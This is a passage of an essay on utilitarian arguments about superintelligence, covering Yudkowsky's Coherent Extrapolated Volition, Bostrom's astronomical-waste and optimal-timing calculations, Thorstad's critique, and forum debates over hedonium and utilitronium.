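Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) worked this idea into a proposal for what a superintelligence should do first. The paper begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI works out what people would want under four conditions, and acts where their answers agree.

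The first condition is that people knew more, as with the boxes. The second is that they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might find a simple one after another week of thought. The third is that they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it, the AI leaves out his wish to kill. The fourth is that people "had grown up farther together", so the AI considers how they would influence one another as well as what each would conclude alone.

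Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to keep track of how much weight to give its predictions. He used "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, "muddle" for how far they contradict one another, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

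His rules made it easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake. In general, the AI should need wider agreement to steer humanity into one narrow kind of future than to rule one out.

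He proposed several further safeguards:

- If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down, and would not guess.
- Until the AI was finally set going, its makers could stop it but not adjust the result to suit themselves. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not."
- A person called the Last Judge might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky had not decided whether this was necessary, and thought it would be hard to arrange safely.

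CEV was only a first step. The AI would determine what humanity wanted and might then replace itself with something quite different, if humanity wanted that. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want emergency help and a few new background rules for the world, and would then prefer to make their own future.

He gave two main reasons for not programming the right morality into an AI directly. One was that any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. The other was fairness, which he tested by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would not want them to write their own morality into it. The best advice he could give them was to consult what everybody would want on reflection, so he thought he should follow it too. The advice applies equally to a total utilitarian tempted to program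 an AI to maximise happiness.

### If everyone became a utilitarian

If every human being would become a hedonistic total utilitarian with enough knowledge and reflection, their extrapolated wishes would be strong, clear and unanimous. They would want all matter and energy turned into hedonium, including whatever was keeping them alive. CEV would then produce utilitronium or replace itself with a system that did.

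Yudkowsky did not discuss this case, but he wrote that if some chain of moral reasoning is so evident that any open-minded human must follow it, CEV would arrive at it. He took account of this possibility in his planning, but added, "I don't think this is what will happen".

CEV includes people's wish to live, which Yudkowsky explicitly mentions, but that wish might not survive reflection. The AI dropped Fred's wish to kill Steve after working out that a better-informed Fred would disown it. It would also drop people's wish to live if reflection would make them see it as a bias in favour of their own species.

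He thought this unlikely because of his view of morality. He found it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of what we should care about, and expected that people would have to decide. CEV extrapolates human psychology, and humans value many things besides pleasure, a claim he later made central to his case against simple goals for AI. His own list in 2004 included love, fairness, self-reliance, moral argument and "juvenile mischief". He also described a future in which robots protect people from all pain and distress with no regard for liberty, which a strict hedonist would not value for its own sake. He judged that in such a world "the future of humankind is lost".

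These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would end up a hedonist. Philosophers who have spent their careers on population ethics still disagree about the total view, which also suggests that reflection does not lead everyone to it. But CEV depends on what people would think after far more reflection than anyone has managed, and Yudkowsky insisted that its results would surprise us. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thought that even most abolitionists among them would recoil from interracial marriage. He wrote that something about the far future is guaranteed to horrify us. If so, our horror at being replaced by hedonium is only weak evidence that our wiser selves would reject it.

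The bias towards caution would give humans some protection. A universe of hedonium is about as narrow a future as anyone could choose, so it would need very wide agreement, and a firm minority could probably block it. While he was still writing, Yudkowsky began to worry that this bias would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, and decided that a strong enough consensus should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole system. He also accepted as "a real possibility" that 80% of humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He guessed that humanity would adopt something like a bill of rights, but would not include one at the start because he did not trust himself to write it.

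Suppose the one remaining check, the Last Judge, looks ahead and sees hedonium in place of people. The extrapolation may have gone wrong, or it may have worked perfectly and found a moral insight that we are not yet ready for. A veto would save humanity in either case, but humanity would then survive because one person living today rejected the result, not because of humankind's extrapolated wishes.

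The conflict between total utilitarianism and human survival therefore remains under CEV, but the outcome depends on a prediction about what people would want if they were wiser. This is still a large change from the 1990s, when Yudkowsky was prepared to let humanity die for a moral truth that might mean nothing to any human being. Under CEV, humanity ends only if humans would choose that on reflection. He had imagined this choice in *The Singularitarian Principles*, where enhanced humans understand the issues and agree to die, and the main change since then was in how he expected humans to choose.

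A convinced total utilitarian has a different complaint, that CEV will waste most of the well-being the universe could hold if the total view is true and people would never come to accept it. In the example with 1,000 units of energy, a humanity that kept everything for itself would produce 10 units of well-being and forgo 990. The machines that could have enjoyed the rest get no say, because CEV starts from the people alive when it is switched on. Yudkowsky thought the trillions or more who might live later could seem to outweigh those already alive, but answered that "we six billion carry the seed complexity" from which any good future would have to grow.

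Yudkowsky wrote that CEV had no moral authority, and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. He did not claim that it would find the right answer, which matters for Bostrom's later comparison between CEV and an AI told to do what is morally right. Yudkowsky described CEV as his attempt "not to be a jerk" to everyone else. He told people who wanted one particular morality to be the only law that he had no time to pick out their argument from the million others he might hear.

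## The astronomical waste argument, 2003

A total utilitarian can object that CEV might waste most of the well-being the universe could hold. Bostrom had estimated the size of that waste a year before Yudkowsky published CEV. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are burning fuel that nobody uses. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support enormous numbers of happy people, so each year we delay colonising space loses the lives that year's energy could have supported. He concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about whether we ever colonise space than about how soon.

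### Counting the lost lives

Bostrom counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. He thought that simulating a person's surroundings convincingly would cost little more than simulating the brain. The number of minds that could run at once is therefore

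10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounded to 10²⁹.

This estimate depends on simulated brains having experiences. Bostrom gave a second estimate that does not. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would prevent over 10¹³ lives, several thousand times Earth's present population. For both estimates, Bostrom assumed that these lives would be worth living. He considered this a modest assumption, since most people think that human lives today usually are.

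On these figures alone, utilitarians should put all their resources into speeding up technology, because colonising space one second sooner would create more lives than any charity could save.

### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom rejected that conclusion because humanity might die out before it colonises anything, and then it would lose the whole future instead of a few seconds of it. Let T be the number of years a colonised supercluster would last, and suppose it produces the same value every year. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total. Cutting the probability of extinction by Δ saves a fraction Δ of the total in expectation. The delay is worth it if

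Δ > d/T

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He said only that galaxies last for billions of years, but the figures match if the future lasts one billion years. At 10³⁸ lives per century, a billion years (10⁷ centuries) holds 10⁴⁵ lives, and one percent of that is 10⁴³. A delay of 10 million years (10⁵ centuries) also loses 10⁴³ lives.

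This comparison depends on how long civilisation could last, not on how many minds it could hold. Someone who thinks that only biological humans can be conscious would count 10²³ potential lives lost per century of delay, and would still accept a delay of 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

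A separate estimate of the loss from delay supports him. Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, reasoned that the universe has existed for at least 10 billion years, so its accessible value is very unlikely to be shrinking by more than one part in 10 billion a year. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a site for effective altruists, applies this to a decade. Failing to use the universe well for ten years loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade carries an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry reserves "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay and suggests a phrase from Bostrom's 2015 talk *Astronomical stakes* for the much larger loss from extinction.

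Faster progress could even reduce the total. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines moving all progress forward by a year. If civilisation ends on a fixed date, for instance when the stars burn out, it gives up a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the final quality, which is probably much higher. But if progress itself brings the end, through some lethal invention, the end also comes a year sooner, and the only net effect is the loss of a year at today's quality. Bostrom's calculation of the loss from delay assumes a fixed end date, while people who expect AI to kill us are worried about an end that progress causes.

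Bostrom's rule of thumb is "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome, defined as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Nobody can calculate what an action will lead to over a billion years, so a utilitarian needs something easier to estimate. Bostrom has compared the problem to that of a chess program, which looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and then scores the position by simple features, such as how many pieces each side has and how safe the king is. A utilitarian would use existential risk as the equivalent of that score.

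He does not think maxipok always holds. If some futures would be far worse than extinction, for example, it might be right to accept a little more existential risk to make them less likely. The rule also works best if nearly all futures are either very good or nearly worthless, an assumption that critics attacked in 2026.

### If the danger continues

The trade of one percentage point for 10 million years assumes that civilisation will last about a billion years if it survives the present danger. Many people who worry about existential risk also think the risk is very high, perhaps 20% this century. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) argues that these beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a civilisation that faces such a risk in every century will not last long.

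His simplest model gives each century the same value v and the same probability r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this is only 4v. At 0.1%, it is 999v.

If the risk is 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth lowers it to 18%. Surviving the century is worth v for this century plus an expected 4v afterwards, or 5v in total, so the reduction is worth 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If the risk is 2% per century, a tenth of it is only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50v, so the reduction is still worth 0.1v. A more pessimistic estimate of the risk therefore doesn't make the same proportional reduction more valuable. Lowering a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, or five years of civilisation, whereas Bostrom's figure was 10 million years.

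Thorstad tries several ways of raising the figure. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth less than 5v. If every century has the same value, reducing the risk by a tenth in all future centuries at once would be worth only five-ninths of v.

Bostrom's simulated minds would multiply much faster than these growth rates allow. On his figures, a computer powered by the Sun alone could run 10²⁵ minds, about 10¹⁵ times the present human population. A civilisation facing a 20% risk per century has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries. If it had built that computer by then, the expected number of future lives would still be astronomical. Thorstad's objection therefore does not make the stakes small for someone who accepts both simulated minds and Bostrom's engineering.

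A risk that stays at 20% per century weakens the case for putting safety before speed, because a civilisation is less likely to reach the stars the longer it takes. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% raises the chance of getting there by 1.25% in relative terms, but each year of delay lowers it by about 0.22%. A delay of less than six years would cancel the gain, no matter how many minds the stars could support.

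The usual reply is that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". We have acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, but the risk will fall if we survive this period. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would then be worth 16v, or 160v if the later risk is 0.01%. But if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the value drops to 0.4v, because humanity would probably die out in one of the other nineteen. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. They should spend heavily on safety if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time they have.

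The calculation comes close to Bostrom's figure only if the risk falls to about one in 10 million per century after two dangerous centuries, which gives an expected future of about a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 8 million years. It would be worth 10 million if civilisation did not also have to survive the second dangerous century. Bostrom's argument thus relies on predicting that existential risk will almost disappear.

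Thorstad finds the usual reasons for that prediction weak. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But if a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, it would have only about twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk as before, and Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs far more. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists fear new technology, and that societies may not spend their money as well as the model assumes.

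He sets aside the further possibility that a superintelligence could end the time of perils by taking control of civilisation and managing its risks. This may be the most promising version of the reply for a total utilitarian, but the superintelligence could make the future safe without keeping any humans in it.

### What has to survive

Bostrom describes existential risks as threats to "Earth-originating intelligent life", a phrase that also covers machines built by humans. In his larger estimate, nearly all the future lives are simulations. If humans died out and their conscious, happy creations colonised the supercluster, those 10³⁸ lives per century would still exist. A total utilitarian would regret the lost human lives, but their loss would barely change the total.

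Bostrom estimated that the supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans or 10³⁸ simulated ones, so reserving it for biological humans forever would give up all but one part in 10¹⁵ of the possible lives. Although Bostrom did not draw this conclusion, a total utilitarian who counts simulated minds would have to regard such a permanent and drastic loss of potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died.

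In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future of humanity as a curve whose height is the value at each moment, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. In the comments on Ord's forum post about the work, the philosopher William MacAskill asked what "humanity" covers, listing species that humans evolve into, uploaded people, AI systems aligned with human wishes, and unaligned AI systems that still produce something of moral value. Ord answered that he meant the word broadly and wanted to include "any worthy successors to homo sapiens".

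Ord assumed that these successors could steer the future towards what matters and would also matter themselves, though he was not sure that his framework needed either condition. The euphoric minds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which can no longer plan or use language, would not meet the first condition. But a total utilitarian has no reason to require the ability to steer the future, because a being's pleasure adds to the total whether or not it has that ability.

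MacAskill also suggested that others might use the resources if humans died out. He thought a person could reasonably give a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the same solar systems. If these chances are independent, the resources have only a 1% chance of going unused. If the other civilisations would also be as good as ours, the loss from human extinction would be about a hundredth of what Bostrom's argument suggests. This would not apply if a machine caused our extinction and then used the resources itself.

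The argument gives total utilitarians strong reasons to protect humans until machines can take over, because until then only humans can bring about the future that total utilitarians value. A machine that killed everyone and filled the supercluster with paperclips would waste all of that value, and so would machines that seemed happy but felt nothing. More research would be worth a delay of 10 million years if it made this second mistake one percentage point less likely. A thousand-year pause would lose only a millionth of the total value.

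Bostrom's 2013 paper gives uncertainty about what has value as another reason to keep options open. Without that uncertainty, there is no reason left to wait once the successors are ready and research can't make them any safer. Each further century of delay then means 10³⁸ fewer lives, which a total utilitarian would weigh against the lives of perhaps ten billion humans.

### Speed for the people already alive

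Bostrom treated utilitarians who take a person-affecting view separately. On that view, extinction is bad because it harms people who exist, and the absence of the 10⁴⁵ future lives harms no one. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 would live to see colonisation, extinction would make each of them lose a few decades of life. Bostrom considered such an extinction a terrible disaster, but comparable in scale with poverty and disease, so preventing it would be one important cause among several.

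He thought, however, that there was a real chance that some living people would see colonisation. Medicine might learn to stop aging, or a technological singularity might arrive within their lifetimes, and they could live for billions of subjective years. Even a small chance of this would be worth a great deal. But humanity and these particular people would both have to survive, and only fast progress could save these people from old age. When speed conflicts with safety, a total utilitarian should always choose safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that everyone dies in a catastrophe.

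In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies this choice. He considers only people who already exist and leaves out speculative matters such as digital minds with moral status. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Instead, he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation.

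In the simplest model, people choose between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

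(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The next model lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls continuously at a rate s. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

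t = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, which makes s about 0.105. The best delay is then about eight months, and the risk at launch is still almost 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years, after which the risk has fallen to the same 19%. From then on, another year of waiting would lose more people to ordinary death than the extra safety would save.

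Bostrom set aside the matching calculation for future generations, but a rough version is simple. With the same 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, and a future of a billion years at stake, another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than one part in a billion. That holds until the risk falls to about one in 100 million, which takes about 160 years. Without better medicine, everyone alive today would be dead by then. If other dangers brought a 0.1% chance of extinction in each year of waiting, the best delay would fall to about 29 years.

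A person-affecting view assigns no value to creating happy machines, so it protects humans from being replaced by them. But on these figures, its followers would launch after eight months with a 19% chance of killing everyone. Total utilitarians would wait for generations, even though they have no lasting reason to prefer humans to machines.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is usually short too. An early launch is better if safety progress is slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. If people care less about the distant future, they should usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, they should wait less. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, or less time to wait for a later one, so giving extra weight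 to the worst off also shortens the best delay.

In another model, Bostrom separates the years before the technology exists from a deliberate pause once it does. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers have the system to study, so a pause of months or a few years is most useful then. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military projects or becoming permanent.

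Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI development. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic discussing *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the website LessWrong accepted that the calculation might be technically correct, but expected people to quote it in support of acceleration even though it assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem.

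In his headnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained that he had planned to cover the impersonal case for reducing existential risk as well, but had put it off to future work "which might never get done". He told the LessWrong critic that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more plausible view, and so worth studying separately.

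## Hedonium named and disputed, 2007 to 2015

In his larger estimate of astronomical waste, Bostrom counted simulated people leading roughly human lives. A hedonist could get more pleasure from the same stars by running only the parts of a mind needed for pleasure. People on internet forums gave the result several names and argued about the idea for years before Bostrom described it in *Superintelligence* in 2014.

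### The names

In June 2010 a user called PeerInfinity created an entry for "utilitronium" on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had founded the year before. PeerInfinity noted in the page history that the word was hard to find on Google but appeared in some of the site's comments (LessWrong, 2010). An early version gave the utilitarian example of computronium running minds that feel the greatest pleasure any mind can. PeerInfinity removed that example two days later, leaving the paperclip maker as the only one.

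The first version also linked to "utilitronium shockwave", the conversion of all matter into utilitronium, spreading outwards at nearly the speed of light. The phrase is therefore older than the Facebook posts of 2012 and 2013 that the British philosopher David Pearce gathered in *Social Media Pre-2014*. It is unclear who used it first.

LessWrong's wiki had a separate entry for "orgasmium", which it described as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness and constant, supreme bliss. Around January 2011 a contributor objected to treating "orgasmium" and "utilitronium" as synonyms, because utilitronium is whatever its creator values most and, unlike orgasmium, need not feel anything. The wiki later renamed the entry "hedonium". EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits that word to Carl Shulman, later Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, who used it in a March 2012 blog essay, "Are pain and pleasure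 equally energy-efficient?"

### Whether pleasure costs as much as pain

Shulman compared hedonium with its opposite, dolorium, which is hardware optimised to produce the most pain per unit of energy. He wrote, "by symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D" (quoted in Knutsson 2017), where H is the number of units of pleasure hedonium yields per joule and D is the number of units of pain dolorium yields per joule.

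Human experience seems to count against Shulman, because our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. He gave an evolutionary explanation. An animal loses all its future offspring to a deadly injury but gains far less from a single sex act, so the pain of the injury may well exceed the pleasure of orgasm. This difference reflects what helped our ancestors reproduce and does not limit what an engineer could build. Shulman saw no problem with the idea of pleasures so intense that a life combining them with great pains would be satisfying on balance. He granted that measuring pleasure and pain involves definitions and value judgments, but he thought the symmetry between them held up when judged by how agents choose between pleasures and pains and by how many neurons or their equivalents are involved.

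The ratio of H to D matters a great deal for a future that machines have optimised. If a fraction a of the available energy E goes to hedonium and a fraction b to dolorium, the total is

V = E × (aH − bD)

Suppose hedonium gets 90% of the energy and dolorium gets 1%. If H = D, the total is 0.89 × EH, which is close to the maximum. If a unit of energy can produce a hundred times as much pain as pleasure, so that D = 100H, the total is (0.9 − 1) × EH, and the future is worse than an empty universe. On Shulman's assumption that H = D, the balance of good and bad depends on the goals of the people or machines in charge. Far more people want to create happiness than suffering for its own sake, so a total utilitarian who accepts the assumption has grounds for optimism.

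The formula covers only matter that someone has optimised for feeling. Machines built to work or compete might suffer as a side effect. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding argues that if intense suffering gave animals an advantage, it could do the same for artificial beings in a competitive future. Designers who want the most motivated workers might give them the worst pains possible.

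Knutsson's main objection is that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain. He compares Shulman's question with asking whether a joule produces more "fearons" of fear or more "pridons" of pride, which has no answer until someone defines the units. One academic proposal is to count the smallest differences a subject can notice. But a machine might register an enormous number of tiny differences without suffering especially badly, and Knutsson thinks we might feel that it had cheated. His objection also applies to total utilitarianism, which needs such units to add up well-being.

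Knutsson also points out that H measures efficiency, not intensity. If mild pleasures take fewer resources per unit than strong ones, the best hedonium would be mildly pleasant, and the name "orgasmium" would be misleading. It would resemble Parfit's imagined population, whose lives contain only muzak and potatoes.

Vinding asks why anyone should assume symmetry. On the Epicurean view, the best possible state is the complete absence of pain and disturbance, so hedonium could produce no pleasure beyond it. And even if pleasure and pain can be equally intense, he does not think that one being's pleasure can make up for another's agony. If it could, it would be right in principle to torture some beings for the enjoyment of others. Shulman's defenders can answer that human intuitions come from a narrow and skewed range of experience. Vinding seems right to reply that we are also far from having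 felt the worst possible pain, so our ignorance is no reason to assume symmetry. H = D is a reasonable starting guess for someone who knows nothing about how matter produces feeling, and Shulman presented it as a default expectation, but his optimistic conclusion is no more certain than that guess.

### Pearce's shockwave

Pearce co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom in 1998, according to EA Forum's *David Pearce*, and wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. He is a negative utilitarian, meaning he prioritizes reducing suffering over creating happiness. Philosophers have long objected that this view implies we should destroy the world, because doing so would end all suffering. Knutsson (2019) traces the argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius in 1955 and, in English, to R. N. Smart in 1958.

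Pearce, in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, suggests that this gets the danger backwards. He argues that once intelligent beings have removed the biology of suffering, a negative utilitarian has no duties left and can leave everyone alone, while a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, still has almost all of theirs. Classical utilitarians designed their theory for legislators, who could not rebuild their citizens, but with mature biotechnology it seems to require people to convert all accessible matter and energy into utilitronium, "not least human and nonhuman animals". They would have to send self-replicating probes through the galaxy and then the local supercluster at close to the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe put everything else out of reach.

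Pearce concludes that utilitarians have a prima facie duty to work towards the shockwave now, even though the technology may be thousands of years away, because they cannot count happiness for less merely because it comes later. This is the argument for replacement given at the beginning, with humans included in the raw material.

Pearce also denies that a negative utilitarian should welcome human extinction, because only humans or their successors could end the suffering of wild animals. This is a good reply if the extinction leaves the animals alive, but it does not cover the case of someone who could painlessly end all life at once.

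Suppose that the humans in the earlier example with 1,000 units of energy never suffer. A classical utilitarian scores a human world at 10, a hedonium world at 1,000 and an empty world at 0. A strict negative utilitarian scores all three at 0. Pearce is therefore right that only the classical utilitarian has a reason to replace happy people with hedonium. But the strict negative utilitarian has no reason to keep the people either, and any chance of suffering returning would make the empty world the better choice.

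### Gradients of bliss

Instead of uniform pleasure, Pearce proposes "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". People would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be better than the best that anyone feels today. If human experience now runs from −10 to +10, engineers could shift it to a range from +70 to +100. Touching a hot stove might then lower someone's mood from 95 to 72. The drop would give them a reason to pull their hand away, but they would still feel far better than they ever had before the change.

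Pearce argues that intelligence depends on differences in pleasure. A creature with an electrode permanently stimulating its reward centre cannot think critically, he says, because everything it does feels equally good. Orgasm is also not about anything, unlike delight in a proof or a friend. He expects evolution to select against any tendency to enjoy orgasms around the clock, but thinks minds with gradients of pleasure could look after themselves and the universe indefinitely.

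A classical utilitarian will value these advantages only as practical ones. Pearce says that "for the foreseeable future" even strict classical utilitarians must work for gradients of bliss, because somebody has to stay intelligent enough to get the work done. Once that work is done, a classical utilitarian would judge a mind whose pleasure averages 85 to be worse than one that stays at 100, and its thinking would use energy that could produce more pleasure. If unfeeling machines could do the maintenance, the argument for intelligent bliss would no longer hold, and the classical utilitarian would again be committed to the utilitronium shockwave.

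Pearce admits that utilitronium "leaves almost everyone cold", which he attributes mainly to the loss of self. If your matter and energy were turned into undifferentiated bliss, the bliss would not seem to be yours, whereas if only your usual mood were raised, you would seem to keep your memories, values and most of your preferences. He leaves open whether this difference is real, whether it matters morally, and whether the idea of a lasting self makes sense.

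He then points out that people do not complain about losing their sense of identity during orgasm, and mostly wish it lasted longer. He asks whether anyone would want far more intense bliss to stop if it were available forever. Perhaps nobody would while feeling it, but that does not settle whether they should begin. People who enjoy losing themselves for a minute expect to come back and remember it. Being unable to want something to stop can also be a symptom of damage, as it is with some drugs.

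Still, the explanation creates a problem for anyone who accepts the total view but rejects hedonium. On that view, well-being counts no matter whose it is, so losing a self is bad only if it lowers the total. Someone who thinks the loss is bad in itself has given up the total view. Pearce also mentions a compromise in which hedonium fills the universe outside a small region that intelligent beings keep for themselves.

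### Happiness as one value among many

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky guessed that pleasure was the most likely candidate for objective good. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that pleasure is only one of the things worth having. He recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be much more fun than the real work, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible, "so I'll make sure never to take them".

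This exchange is useful because neither man disputes how the pill would feel. If Yudkowsky wanted discovery only for the joy, he should take the pill. He refuses, so he must want something else as well. He accepts that most of what we do makes us happier, but notes that an action can have several effects and we may care about more than one. To show that happiness is the only value, a hedonist would have to show that nothing else ever counts for its own sake.

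He still sees no value in things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a locked room. He thinks full value requires both a real achievement and someone who enjoys it. He would be disturbed if people fell in love with mindless simulations, even if they never found out. He also cares whether people became happy through their own efforts or because something powerful secretly arranged their lives. His list of basic values includes art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship. He says that becoming "a pleasure center in a vat" would waste humanity's potential.

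One commenter objected that Yudkowsky must value these things because valuing them makes him happy. That makes hedonism true by definition, since any choice would then count as pursuing happiness, even refusing to take the happiness pill.

A better reply is that Yudkowsky has shown what he wants, and people can want things that are not good for them. Humans evolved curiosity, a need for company and a dislike of monotony because these traits helped their ancestors survive. A hedonist can say that our distaste for hedonium comes from these traits and from attachment to the self, and that a mind without them would see nothing missing. But we also evolved to like pleasure, so if evolution's influence discredits our love of friendship, it might discredit our love of pleasure too. The hedonist has to add that pleasure is special because we can tell it is good just by feeling it. Even if that is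 true, it does not show that pleasure is the only good, which it must be for hedonium to be the best use of matter.

The reply was also weaker against Yudkowsky in 2007 than it would have been ten years earlier, when he judged a good future by a truth that might hold regardless of what humans wanted. By 2007 he judged it by what humans would want on reflection. If they would want more than happiness, an AI that produced only happiness would fail by that standard.

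### Why complex values might rule out a uniform universe

Vladimir_Nesov and colleagues state without argument that no homogeneous arrangement is best for complex values. The claim is plausible, but having several values is not enough to make it true. Suppose pleasure yields 3 units of value per joule, knowledge yields 2, and total value is the sum of the two. With 100 joules, an even split gives 150 + 100 = 250, while using all 100 for pleasure gives 300, so the best universe is still pure hedonium even though knowledge has value of its own.

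The result changes if the values depend on each other. Yudkowsky's view that discovery needs both a real finding and someone to enjoy it is a dependence of this sort. To model it, let p be the energy spent on pleasure and d the energy spent on discovery, and let the value be

W = √(p × d), with p + d = 100

If all the energy goes to pleasure, W is zero, so pure hedonium is worthless by this measure. A split of 90 to 10 gives 30, and an even split gives the maximum of 50.

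A total utilitarian might answer by finding the best small arrangement, such as one happy scientist making one discovery, and filling the universe with copies. This works only if each copy adds as much as the original. For discovery, repetition plausibly adds less, because only one of the scientists found something that nobody knew. So the argument against a uniform universe requires more than the existence of several values. It also requires that some of those values depend on each other or have diminishing returns, and that variety across the whole universe matters. Many people would accept both of these further claims, but a hedonist accepts neither.

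### Whether a minimal mind would be happy

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged hedonium on the hedonist's own terms. His essay "Hedonium's semantic problem", dated 9 April 2015 on the EA Forum, begins with the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters, without understanding any of them. Armstrong agrees that shuffling symbols is not enough for understanding, but he thinks a machine can understand if its symbols correspond to the world. A brain that formed by chance in empty space and went through the same states as Napoleon's would not be thinking about a battle, because nothing around it would match its thoughts and its predictions would fail.

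Armstrong then imagines the crudest possible hedonium, a program with a counter labelled "My_happiness" that repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" forever. If English speakers swapped the words "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would describe a universe of agony, so the label cannot be what makes the program happy. He wants the program's structure to allow only one sensible interpretation, so that an outside analyst would have to conclude that its memory was a memory even if it were labelled "spatula".

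This requires a complex program. If the happiest experience builds on an earlier happy memory, the program has to store, retrieve and use memories every time it runs. It can't just point to a memory stored elsewhere, because someone could change that memory without changing the program. If the program expects to become happier, it must be capable of surprise. But if every copy goes through the same steps, its expectations are always right or always wrong, and Armstrong doubts that these count as expectations. He also doubts that a mind whose identity depends on being able to explore could keep that identity in a universe packed with copies of itself.

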